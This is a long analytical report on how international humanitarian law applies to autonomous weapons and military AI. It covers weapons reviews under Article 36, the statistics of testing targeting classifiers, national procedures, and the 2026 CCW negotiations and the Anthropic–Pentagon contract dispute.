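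The two positions are closest on checks that can only stop an attack. If software calls off a strike because it wrongly detects a child, the attacker loses a chance to hit a target, whereas software that wrongly approves a strike can kill civilians. A check that only stops attacks can still do harm if it makes commanders willing to launch in places they would otherwise avoid. The ICRC says that no technical feature fulfils the duty of precaution by itself.

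They differ most on evaluation. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that military use of AI leads to a "mechanization" of targeting law, whose principles have relatively indeterminate elements. Staff could, for example, replace "excessive" with a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. Software would apply the number more consistently than people do, but somebody would have made the evaluation before knowing the circumstances. That might be acceptable for missiles over an empty sea, where the circumstances hardly vary, but in a city the number would often be wrong.

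States agree that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons but differ on how. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026) that many of these differences come from older disputes about interpretation, which autonomous weapons sharpen. To make the discussion concrete, their compendium presents 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with a list of legal questions (UNIDIR, *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, 2026). It deliberately gives no answers. States could use it to find out whether they disagree about the law or the facts, for example by applying the rules to the same munition in different traffic conditions.

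### The Martens clause

The treaties do not cover every case, and their drafters expected this. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed a clause for such cases, now called the Martens Clause. Under its modern form, in Article 1(2) of the Protocol, people remain protected where no treaty applies by international law derived from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

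On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies to matters that treaties don't cover. On a wider reading, courts should prefer the more humane meaning when a rule is unclear. On the widest reading, humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful even if no other rule prohibits it.

Governments argued about this before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, when it considered the legality of nuclear weapons. Britain argued that the clause cannot make a weapon unlawful without a customary rule against that weapon. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant. In its 1996 opinion the court confirmed that the clause still applies and called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. It did not settle whether the clause can prohibit a weapon on its own.

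Human Rights Watch relies on the widest reading, arguing that letting machines decide whom to kill offends both humanity and public conscience. It cites opposition from governments, experts and the public as evidence. Opponents reply that opinion varies between countries and over time, and that states have not agreed how to measure public conscience or who would measure it. Armies would struggle to know the law if polls could make a weapon unlawful.

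The clause makes little difference to the munition on the road, because the ordinary rules already prohibit that attack. The ICRC leaves the clause out of its analysis and still derives strict limits from distinction, proportionality and precautions. The widest reading of the clause would matter most for a weapon that satisfied all of those rules and still selected people to kill, such as an autonomous weapon that attacked only soldiers and reliably spared the wounded and those surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a weapon that could do this in real combat.

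## How states review new weapons and whether the reviews can handle AI

A weapons review is a government's legal check on whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a loitering munition, the government has to measure in advance how often the classifier mistakes a farm truck for an army truck, because a commander about to launch it cannot stop to do so. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires these reviews but leaves its key terms undefined. Those gaps matter more for AI because its software can change every month, whereas most weapons change little once an army has bought them.

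### What Article 36 requires

A state must carry out the review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". It has to check the weapon against the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. Buchan describes the duty as gatekeeping. Reviewers should reject weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict the use of those that would be unlawful only in some circumstances.

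The duty to review a weapon begins when a state starts studying it, which includes paying a university to research it, although a review at that point can be brief. If a police force is developing surveillance software, the review is due once the state sees a military use for it. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review even if the seller's government has approved it, because manufacturers may exaggerate and the buyer may plan to use the weapon differently.

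Article 36 does not specify who conducts the review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official could conduct it, or even a commander advised by a lawyer. Buchan doubts that commanders could review complex AI, since they would rarely have the technical knowledge or be able to question the developers. The reviewer does not need to be an engineer but must understand the test results well enough to draw legal conclusions from them. The review does not cover whether the weapon is ethical or worth its price.

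The main handbook is still the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, which Lawand (2006) wrote after consulting government experts. *Keeping up with conflict*, published in The Strategist in 2019, mentioned a forthcoming update, but the ICRC's page for the guide showed no later edition in August 2026.

### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

Article 36 binds states that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States and Israel, only if it has become customary law. That is hard to prove because, as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox.

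Those who argue that customary law requires weapons reviews note that most states have accepted Article 36, and that a declaration signed in St Petersburg in 1868 already contained a similar obligation. Buchan replies that most of the Protocol's members probably do not conduct reviews. He knows of only two non-members that do, the United States and Israel, and neither accepts that custom requires it. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has said that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them obligatory.

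The ICRC also relies on Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it. Buchan agrees that a state cannot do this without checking a weapon before its forces use it. But this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it does not cover the study and development stages or other branches of international law. A non-member could therefore wait until the loitering munition was ready for service, when changing its design would be expensive.

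The disagreement has limited effect on what armies may do. The customary ban on indiscriminate weapons binds every state, and a government can hardly obey it without examining the weapons it buys.

### A review step by step

Buchan and the ICRC's guide describe the same general order for a review. The loitering munition from the previous section, which uses a classifier to find military vehicles, illustrates each step.

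1. **Describe the weapon and its intended use.** The reviewer records the warhead, the flight time, how developers trained and tested the classifier, which targets it should strike and where. The review covers normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, since a soldier could misuse any weapon.
2. **Check for specific bans.** Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers, among others. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so the munition passes unless its warhead falls under one of these bans.
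3. **Check for superfluous injury.** Article 35 of the Protocol prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. An ordinary explosive warhead for use against vehicles is unlikely to raise this problem.
4. **Check for indiscriminate effects.** The reviewer determines whether users can direct the munition at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For this weapon, the answer depends mostly on the classifier and the limits on where it can fly.
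5. **Check for environmental harm.** Article 35 also prohibits weapons expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. One small warhead would not do that, though the reviewer should consider the effect of using thousands near a chemical plant.
6. **Approve, approve with conditions or refuse.** The conditions should become part of the instructions that commanders and operators follow.

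Buchan argues that the ban on unnecessary suffering rules out using incendiary weapons against people but not against equipment. A reviewer could therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon only for use against empty structures and vehicles. That condition would be worthless unless the army had a reliable way to tell whether a structure or vehicle was empty.

He also imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist that limits its use to the conditions in which it is accurate.

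Proportionality and precautions are harder to review because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. A reviewer can still judge whether a weapon makes these rules harder to follow. Buchan gives the example of Where's Daddy?, a system that the Israeli army used to track suspected militants to their homes. Because this leads to strikes on houses, often in built-up areas, he thinks a review should require commanders to estimate civilian harm carefully before each attack, and that they should also consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller weapon.

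### How many states review weapons and what they publish

The Strategist counted fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Even if all of them belonged to the Protocol, they would make up only about one in nine of its members. ICRC's *Review of new weapons* likewise reports that "only a few" countries have formal procedures. Both sources may miss governments that review weapons without saying so, but a state that has no published procedure, named reviewer or public decisions gives others little reason to believe that it conducts reviews.

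Even states with known procedures usually keep the reviews secret. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew that a classifier fails in fog would attack in fog. That does not justify hiding the review method, because a state could publish the questions its reviewers must answer, the kinds of tests they require, and how often they refuse approval or impose conditions, without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. France has suggested that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on good practice.

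### The American procedure and Directive 3000.09

US policy requires a legal review when the Pentagon acquires a weapon. Autonomous weapons may also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. These officials include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. The directive exempts some weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming fire. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and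 for open reviews, and noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in armed drone operations.

The senior review may apply to few weapons. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019, seven years after it introduced the requirement, that no weapon had yet needed one. A weapon that attacks only targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected is classified as semi-autonomous and normally needs no senior approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected or choosing targets themselves.

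The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews afterwards. The memorandum aims to speed up military use of AI while keeping systems reliable and controllable. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would reduce them if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September. Later that month the Washington Post reported that the new version was still unpublished, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*.

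### The British and Australian procedures

The United Kingdom reviews a weapon even if another country's forces already use it, and again whenever its use or capability changes. Its reviewers also consider how the law is likely to develop, so that the government does not pay for a weapon that a treaty may soon ban. Buchan thinks that Article 36 does not require such forecasts but that a state must review its weapons again when its legal obligations actually change. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore require the states that joined it to review again the weapons they had already approved.

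Australia published a guide to its procedure in April 2024. Its reviewers may find a weapon generally lawful but list "employment considerations" that users must take into account. For autonomous weapons, Australia intends to extend the review across the system's whole life, including its time in service.

The three countries differ most over what triggers another review. Britain reviews a weapon again when its use or capability changes. Australia plans to keep autonomous weapons under continuous review. The 2023 American directive requires new senior approval if a system's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets differ substantially from those already approved, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Under all three approaches, someone must notice a change and judge its importance.

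### Whether targeting software needs a review

Lawyers generally define a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks. A component essential to the attack counts as part of the weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that a sensor installed to guide a missile belongs in the review of that missile. Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome air defence a single weapon system because it runs without interruption from detecting a rocket to launching an interceptor missile.

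Software that only recommends targets is harder to classify, because people make the final decision to strike. Buchan classifies it as a means of warfare, which covers equipment with a direct impact on a force's ability to attack. By this definition, Lavender, The Gospel and Where's Daddy? all need a review, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. Reviews also cover methods of warfare, the general ways in which forces use weapons, so a plan to attack with swarms of drones would need a review even if each drone already had approval.

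The American procedure leaves a gap because it covers weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. A 1979 US Army regulation narrowed the scope further by limiting weapon systems to components that directly injure or damage. Under that definition, a program could supply every target in a campaign without being reviewed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

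General-purpose AI is even harder to review because it has no single normal or expected use for a reviewer to examine. The Washington Post reported that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Segye Ilbo. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, describes a Pentagon policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Approving a model for all uses would be nearly meaningless, because summarising supply reports and picking bombing targets carry very different risks. A useful review would cover one application at a time, including the model version, its input data and the staff who check its output.

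Testing the staff who check an AI system's recommendations is as important as testing the software, because their check protects nobody if they approve every recommendation. Reviewers who test only the software would learn little about what will happen when an army uses it.

### What clean tests can show

Buchan argues that if developers cannot explain a neural network's decisions, a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Statistics can partly address this concern by showing how good a record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

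Suppose testers show the munition's classifier a series of civilian vehicles and count a failure each time it flags one as a target. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent. A classifier that failed more often than that would have had less than a one-in-20 chance of passing every trial. The true failure rate may be lower, but the test is not enough to show that it is.

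Supporting an upper bound of 0.01 per cent on the failure rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, and the testers would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1 per cent.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers photograph 100 civilian vehicles 30 times each and the classifier makes no mistakes. If its mistakes would depend mainly on the model of vehicle, the 3,000 pictures amount to only about 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 3 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many vehicles, places and days the tests covered, as well as how many tests there were.

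In the previous section's example, 980 civilian and 20 military vehicles pass along a road. If the upper bound on its false-positive rate were 0.1 per cent, the classifier would flag at most about one civilian vehicle on average, along with 19 military ones. In that setting a reviewer could know enough to approve the munition without any explanation of how the classifier works.

### Performance that depends on where an army uses the weapon

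That conclusion holds only if the road resembles the test. Suppose the 3,000 clean trials took place in three kinds of conditions:

| Test conditions | Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 2,400 | 0.12% |
| Night | 500 | 0.6% |
| Fog | 100 | 3% |
| All trials together | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The reassuring total comes mostly from tests in clear daylight. The fog results are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, the classifier would flag up to 29 civilian vehicles on the same road, on average, and 19 or fewer military ones. The record does not show that the classifier performs this badly, but a reviewer would have too little evidence to approve it for use in fog.

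Testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes expensive. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, so running 3,000 trials in each would take 72,000 trials. Simulation can provide many trials cheaply, but someone must show that the classifier responds to simulated fog as it does to real fog.

The lack of an explanation for a classifier's decisions does the most harm when conditions change. Suppose the classifier learned to recognise military trucks partly by the mud on them, because the army photographed its own trucks on training grounds. It could pass thousands of tests and then flag muddy farm vehicles as military after a week of rain. If engineers understood what the classifier relied on, they could predict this problem and test for it. Without that understanding, reviewers can rely on the measured failure rate in the conditions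 they tested, but they cannot tell which changes in conditions would make that rate unreliable.

At a 2018 meeting in Geneva, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that autonomous functions work within a "design space", the context that engineers intended, and soon become unpredictable outside it. He thought perfect predictability was impossible and emphasised extensive testing and well-trained operators (Digital Watch, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, 2018).

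The 3/n rule is even less reliable against an enemy, because it assumes that failures occur by chance, and an enemy will look for them and repeat any it finds. Buchan describes an attacker who changes the appearance of a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. A failure that happens once in 100,000 ordinary cases could then happen every time. Reviewers therefore need tests by people who are trying to fool the system. These tests do not produce a simple percentage, so the record would instead show how hard the testers tried, what they knew about the system and what they found.

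### What an update does to the evidence

After an update, the 3,000 trials are evidence about a version the army no longer uses. If the update changed only the radio, and engineers can show that the classifier is untouched, that evidence still applies. If developers retrained the classifier on new pictures, its behaviour may have changed on any input, even if its average accuracy rose, so the new version has no clean trials yet. An army that updated its classifier every week and ran 3,000 new trials each time would run 156,000 a year.

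Testers can keep part of the old evidence by comparing the two versions. If the versions give different answers for at most a fraction d of civilian vehicles, the new failure rate cannot exceed the old one by more than d. The testers only check whether the versions agree, so they can use ordinary, unlabelled recordings of civilian traffic. If the versions agree on all of 30,000 independent recordings, the 3/n rule limits the disagreement rate to about 0.01 per cent, and the upper bound on failures rises only from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent. The 0.1 and 0.01 per cent bounds each hold with 95 per cent confidence, so the combined bound holds with at least 90 per cent. This works for small updates that should leave the classifier's answers unchanged, but an update designed to correct many mistakes will produce many disagreements and needs new tests.

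Developers also cannot keep reusing the same test pictures. If they adjust the classifier until it passes all 3,000, the result shows only that it handles those 3,000. Someone else should keep a separate set that the developers never see.

A weapon that keeps learning in service is the hardest to review because there is no fixed version to test. Two munitions from the same factory could behave differently after a month in different places. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a system that has stopped changing can receive a lasting certificate. That argument applies here, although reviewers need evidence of low risk rather than a proof. The simplest solution is to collect data in the field, retrain the software elsewhere and test the result before sending it back to the army. This is slower, so an enemy that has changed its camouflage may keep its advantage for longer.

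A weapon can also change when its operating procedure changes, even if its code stays the same. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If an army dropped that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. Reviewers must therefore treat the operating procedure as part of what they approve.

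### Earlier, repeated and use-specific reviews

At the 2018 meeting Netta Goussac, a legal adviser at the ICRC, urged governments to begin reviews early in a weapon's development. Early reviews are useful for AI because engineers make legally important choices, such as a classifier's cut-off score, long before the weapon is finished. A reviewer who first sees the finished weapon may have to choose between rejecting an expensive product and approving it with awkward conditions. An early review has little evidence to examine, but it can determine which tests the developers must run and which data they must keep, so that evidence is available when the main review begins.

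States and scholars disagree more about repeated reviews. Some favour continuous review of AI weapons, which is close to Australia's plan. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone smaller, lighter and more fuel-efficient would not require one, but modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's would. His test limits paperwork and works well when a change in function is visible. It is less suited to retraining, which can change how a classifier treats farm trucks without changing its function. Reviewers could state in the original approval how much the software's outputs may change before the approval lapses. Whether a change is material would then depend on a measurement rather than on the developer's description of the update.

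Repeated reviews also need information from the field, which armies may not collect. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff the guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve, but if nobody records how a system changes, reviewers cannot take the changes into account.

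Use-specific reviews approve a weapon for a particular purpose, place and set of conditions. This suits the evidence, since test results apply to the conditions tested. But it is hard to get the limits to the person who launches the weapon. Weapon reviews are often classified, and a commander under attack may not check whether the weapon was approved for use in fog. Reviewers could ask engineers to build limits into the weapon, so that it will not launch in poor visibility or outside an approved area. But a rigid limit could stop soldiers from using a weapon when it offers the best chance of protecting civilians.

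A full review also cannot take place for each attack. Participants at the 2018 meeting discussed the impossibility of legal reviews on the battlefield. The practical division is for reviewers to establish the conditions in which a weapon works and for commanders to check whether those conditions are present. Commanders can do this only if they can observe the conditions. They can apply a limit such as "not in fog", but they cannot apply "only where the traffic resembles the training data" because they cannot see whether it does.

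All three remedies take time, and armies argue that delay can also lead to deaths. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered faster approval of weapons that shoot down drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduces the announcement in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under the order, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and generally finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Services need not repeat a weapon's safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

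The ten-day limit does not by itself weaken the reviews, because it starts only once the lawyers have the information. If developers have already run the right tests, ten days may be enough to judge the results. The instruction to use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions poses a greater risk. A system that worked well in tests over an empty desert may seem comparable to the same system beside a civilian airport, even though the tests included no airliners and failures near the airport would endanger passengers. Reviewers can reuse the desert results for the parts of the system that work the same way in both places, but they need new trials to show that it does not attack airliners.

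## Whether existing law is enough for military AI

Weapons reviewers can apply only existing rules. Since 2014, governments have discussed whether autonomous weapons need new ones, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They disagree about whether the general rules of IHL are clear and strict enough and whether any additions should be legally binding.

### States that want no new limits

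The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November 2026 that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, and that armies can reduce the danger to civilians by using autonomous functions properly. It wanted a non-binding document, which states could apply at once, without waiting to ratify a treaty, and revise as technology and military practice change. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the paper.

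The United States holds that the existing rules are sufficient but need explaining, and that states can explain them without a treaty. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said states still had to work out how IHL rules apply to the use of these weapons and when to review a modified system, according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

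Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It called human control important for obeying IHL but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. One army could then require a person to approve every strike while another counted the order to launch as control, and both could claim to comply. India wanted the discussions to continue but warned against stigmatising new technology or hindering research.

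On the last day of the expert group's work, Türkiye said it accepted sentences containing "must" only as descriptions of duties that each state already has, according to a UN transcript. It denied that accepting them made them customary law, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Its position illustrates a problem with the claim that existing law is enough, because that law differs for states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye and the United States.

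### The limits the ICRC wants to add

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC acknowledges that international humanitarian law already restricts autonomous weapons, but says it "does not provide all the answers". The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all others, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

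The ICRC already regards some unpredictable weapons as indiscriminate by nature, so on its reading of existing law, the ban on unpredictable weapons would be partly a repetition. A treaty would settle that point for the states that joined it.

The ban on targeting people would go further, because soldiers are normally lawful targets. In August 2026, an ICRC working paper proposed wording that covers any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The ICRC's main reason for the ban is the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would get hold of the weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort.

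This rule would still allow autonomous weapons to kill people. The ICRC would permit a munition that destroys a tank, even though this usually kills the crew. The distinction between targeting tanks and targeting fighters therefore depends on tanks being easier to identify and less likely to change status.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Earlier drafts in the expert group contained this limit, but the August paper did not. The limit would stop an army from sending a munition after any building that troops might be using, but it would not protect the farmers in the earlier example, whose trucks a classifier mistakes for military ones. Limits on where and how long the munition may search would help them more.

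### The campaign for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Its paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Like the ICRC, the campaign wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also worries that the talks focus so much on compliance with IHL that they neglect the broader question of human control over force.

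Austria argued for a treaty at the September meeting, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. That is the likely result if every state follows Russia's advice and defines control for itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups also argued for a treaty, saying governments should act before armies come to depend on these weapons.

Supporters of a new treaty often cite the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before such weapons were in wide use, and which had 111 member states in May 2026. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early, but a blinding laser is a specific device with one harmful effect. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to missiles, boats and drones that armies already own, so a treaty on it would have to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones.

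### China's position

China supports developing rules but has not supported a deadline for them. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons: they kill, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, attack regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022, it proposed separating unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones.

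A weapon with all five features would almost certainly be unlawful already, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. A ban limited to such weapons would not cover the loitering munition from the earlier sections if its operator could call it off. China could therefore call for such a ban without giving up much.

China's recent statements have been brief. In September 2026 it welcomed the expert group's report and supported further rules within the CCW, provided states agreed on the next mandate by consensus. In October it abstained from a United Nations committee vote on a call for negotiations. China therefore does not oppose new rules or the consensus requirement that lets any state veto them. Its position would be clearer if it said whether it would accept binding limits on weapons that people can switch off.

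### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The CCW's group of governmental experts began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 member states asked it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

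The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of a weapon and technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on purpose.

The description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific targets and the timing. Choosing a specific group, such as a formation they have identified, counts as choosing specific targets, but choosing a category does not. A munition sent to find military trucks on a road is therefore covered, while one sent against a convoy the operator has picked out is not. As with the American directive, it is unclear what happens if the group scatters.

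The other elements concern how states use these weapons:

- People must exercise judgement and control as needed to comply with the law.
- States should operate the weapons under a responsible human command.
- They should suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area.
- Where feasible, they should be able to stop or neutralise a weapon.
- They should guard against bias in data and AI models, and against people's tendency to trust machines too much.
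- Responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine.

Most of these measures leave the hard decision to the user. An army could decide that a ten-hour search over a whole district was a suitable limit, and the report gives no figure that would rule this out. Austria complained that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed subjects that still needed work, including testing, reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

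An earlier version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), shows what a binding instrument could add. It would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, except small numbers for training and countermeasures. Such a rule could keep these weapons out of arsenals, whereas the rules on attacks apply only when somebody uses a weapon.

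### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report, and finished in the early hours of 21 November. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a protocol in a single year. They argued that states should resolve the remaining differences while negotiating, instead of going through the same discussions again. 日本時事新聞 compared the main proposals with the final document:

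| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the members' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft to the members' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the members' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

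The conference endorsed the experts' elements and told the group to turn them into an instrument that sets out how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether IHL needs further development and recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

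The mandate goes beyond the previous one, which asked only for elements, though the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group still works by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028. The consensus requirement also kept the conference itself from adopting even an agenda or rules of procedure. The final document does not name the states that objected.

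Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia drew out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine's position shows that a country fighting a drone war does not necessarily see a treaty as a threat to its defence.

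Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, A News reported. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions fit the text, which commits members to produce something but doesn't limit how weak it can be.

### Votes, declarations and a way around the veto

The United Nations General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for a 2024 resolution that asked only for further consultations.

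Support for a binding treaty is smaller than that vote suggests. The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, and a state can vote for that while preferring a non-binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries and the figure of about 100 from the conference are better measures of support for a treaty. An Assembly resolution also does not oblige any state to negotiate.

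The CCW itself offers another route. Under Article 8, a state can propose a negotiating conference, which must take place if a majority of members agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 of the 128 members and counts 66 that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. However, some of the 66 may want negotiations only if the major military powers take part. Japan argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of states with advanced technology. A protocol binds only the states that join, so Japan could be bound by rules that its neighbours had not accepted.

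The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions provide evidence for both sides. Governments negotiated them outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. They have led many states to give up these weapons. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they feared Russia and it had never joined the treaty.

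States have also made political declarations about military AI, which are not legally binding. In 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which calls for testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported the first summit's call to action in 2023. About 60 supported the second summit's text in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not.

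This record weakens the American case for a non-binding document. Such a document can be quick to write and revise, but a government that stays out of one because it dislikes the content may stay out of the next one too.

### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, now the Department of War. In later negotiations over military use of its Claude models, the company wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

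Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The talks failed, and in March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which allowed it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement with the department. Its contract reportedly bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

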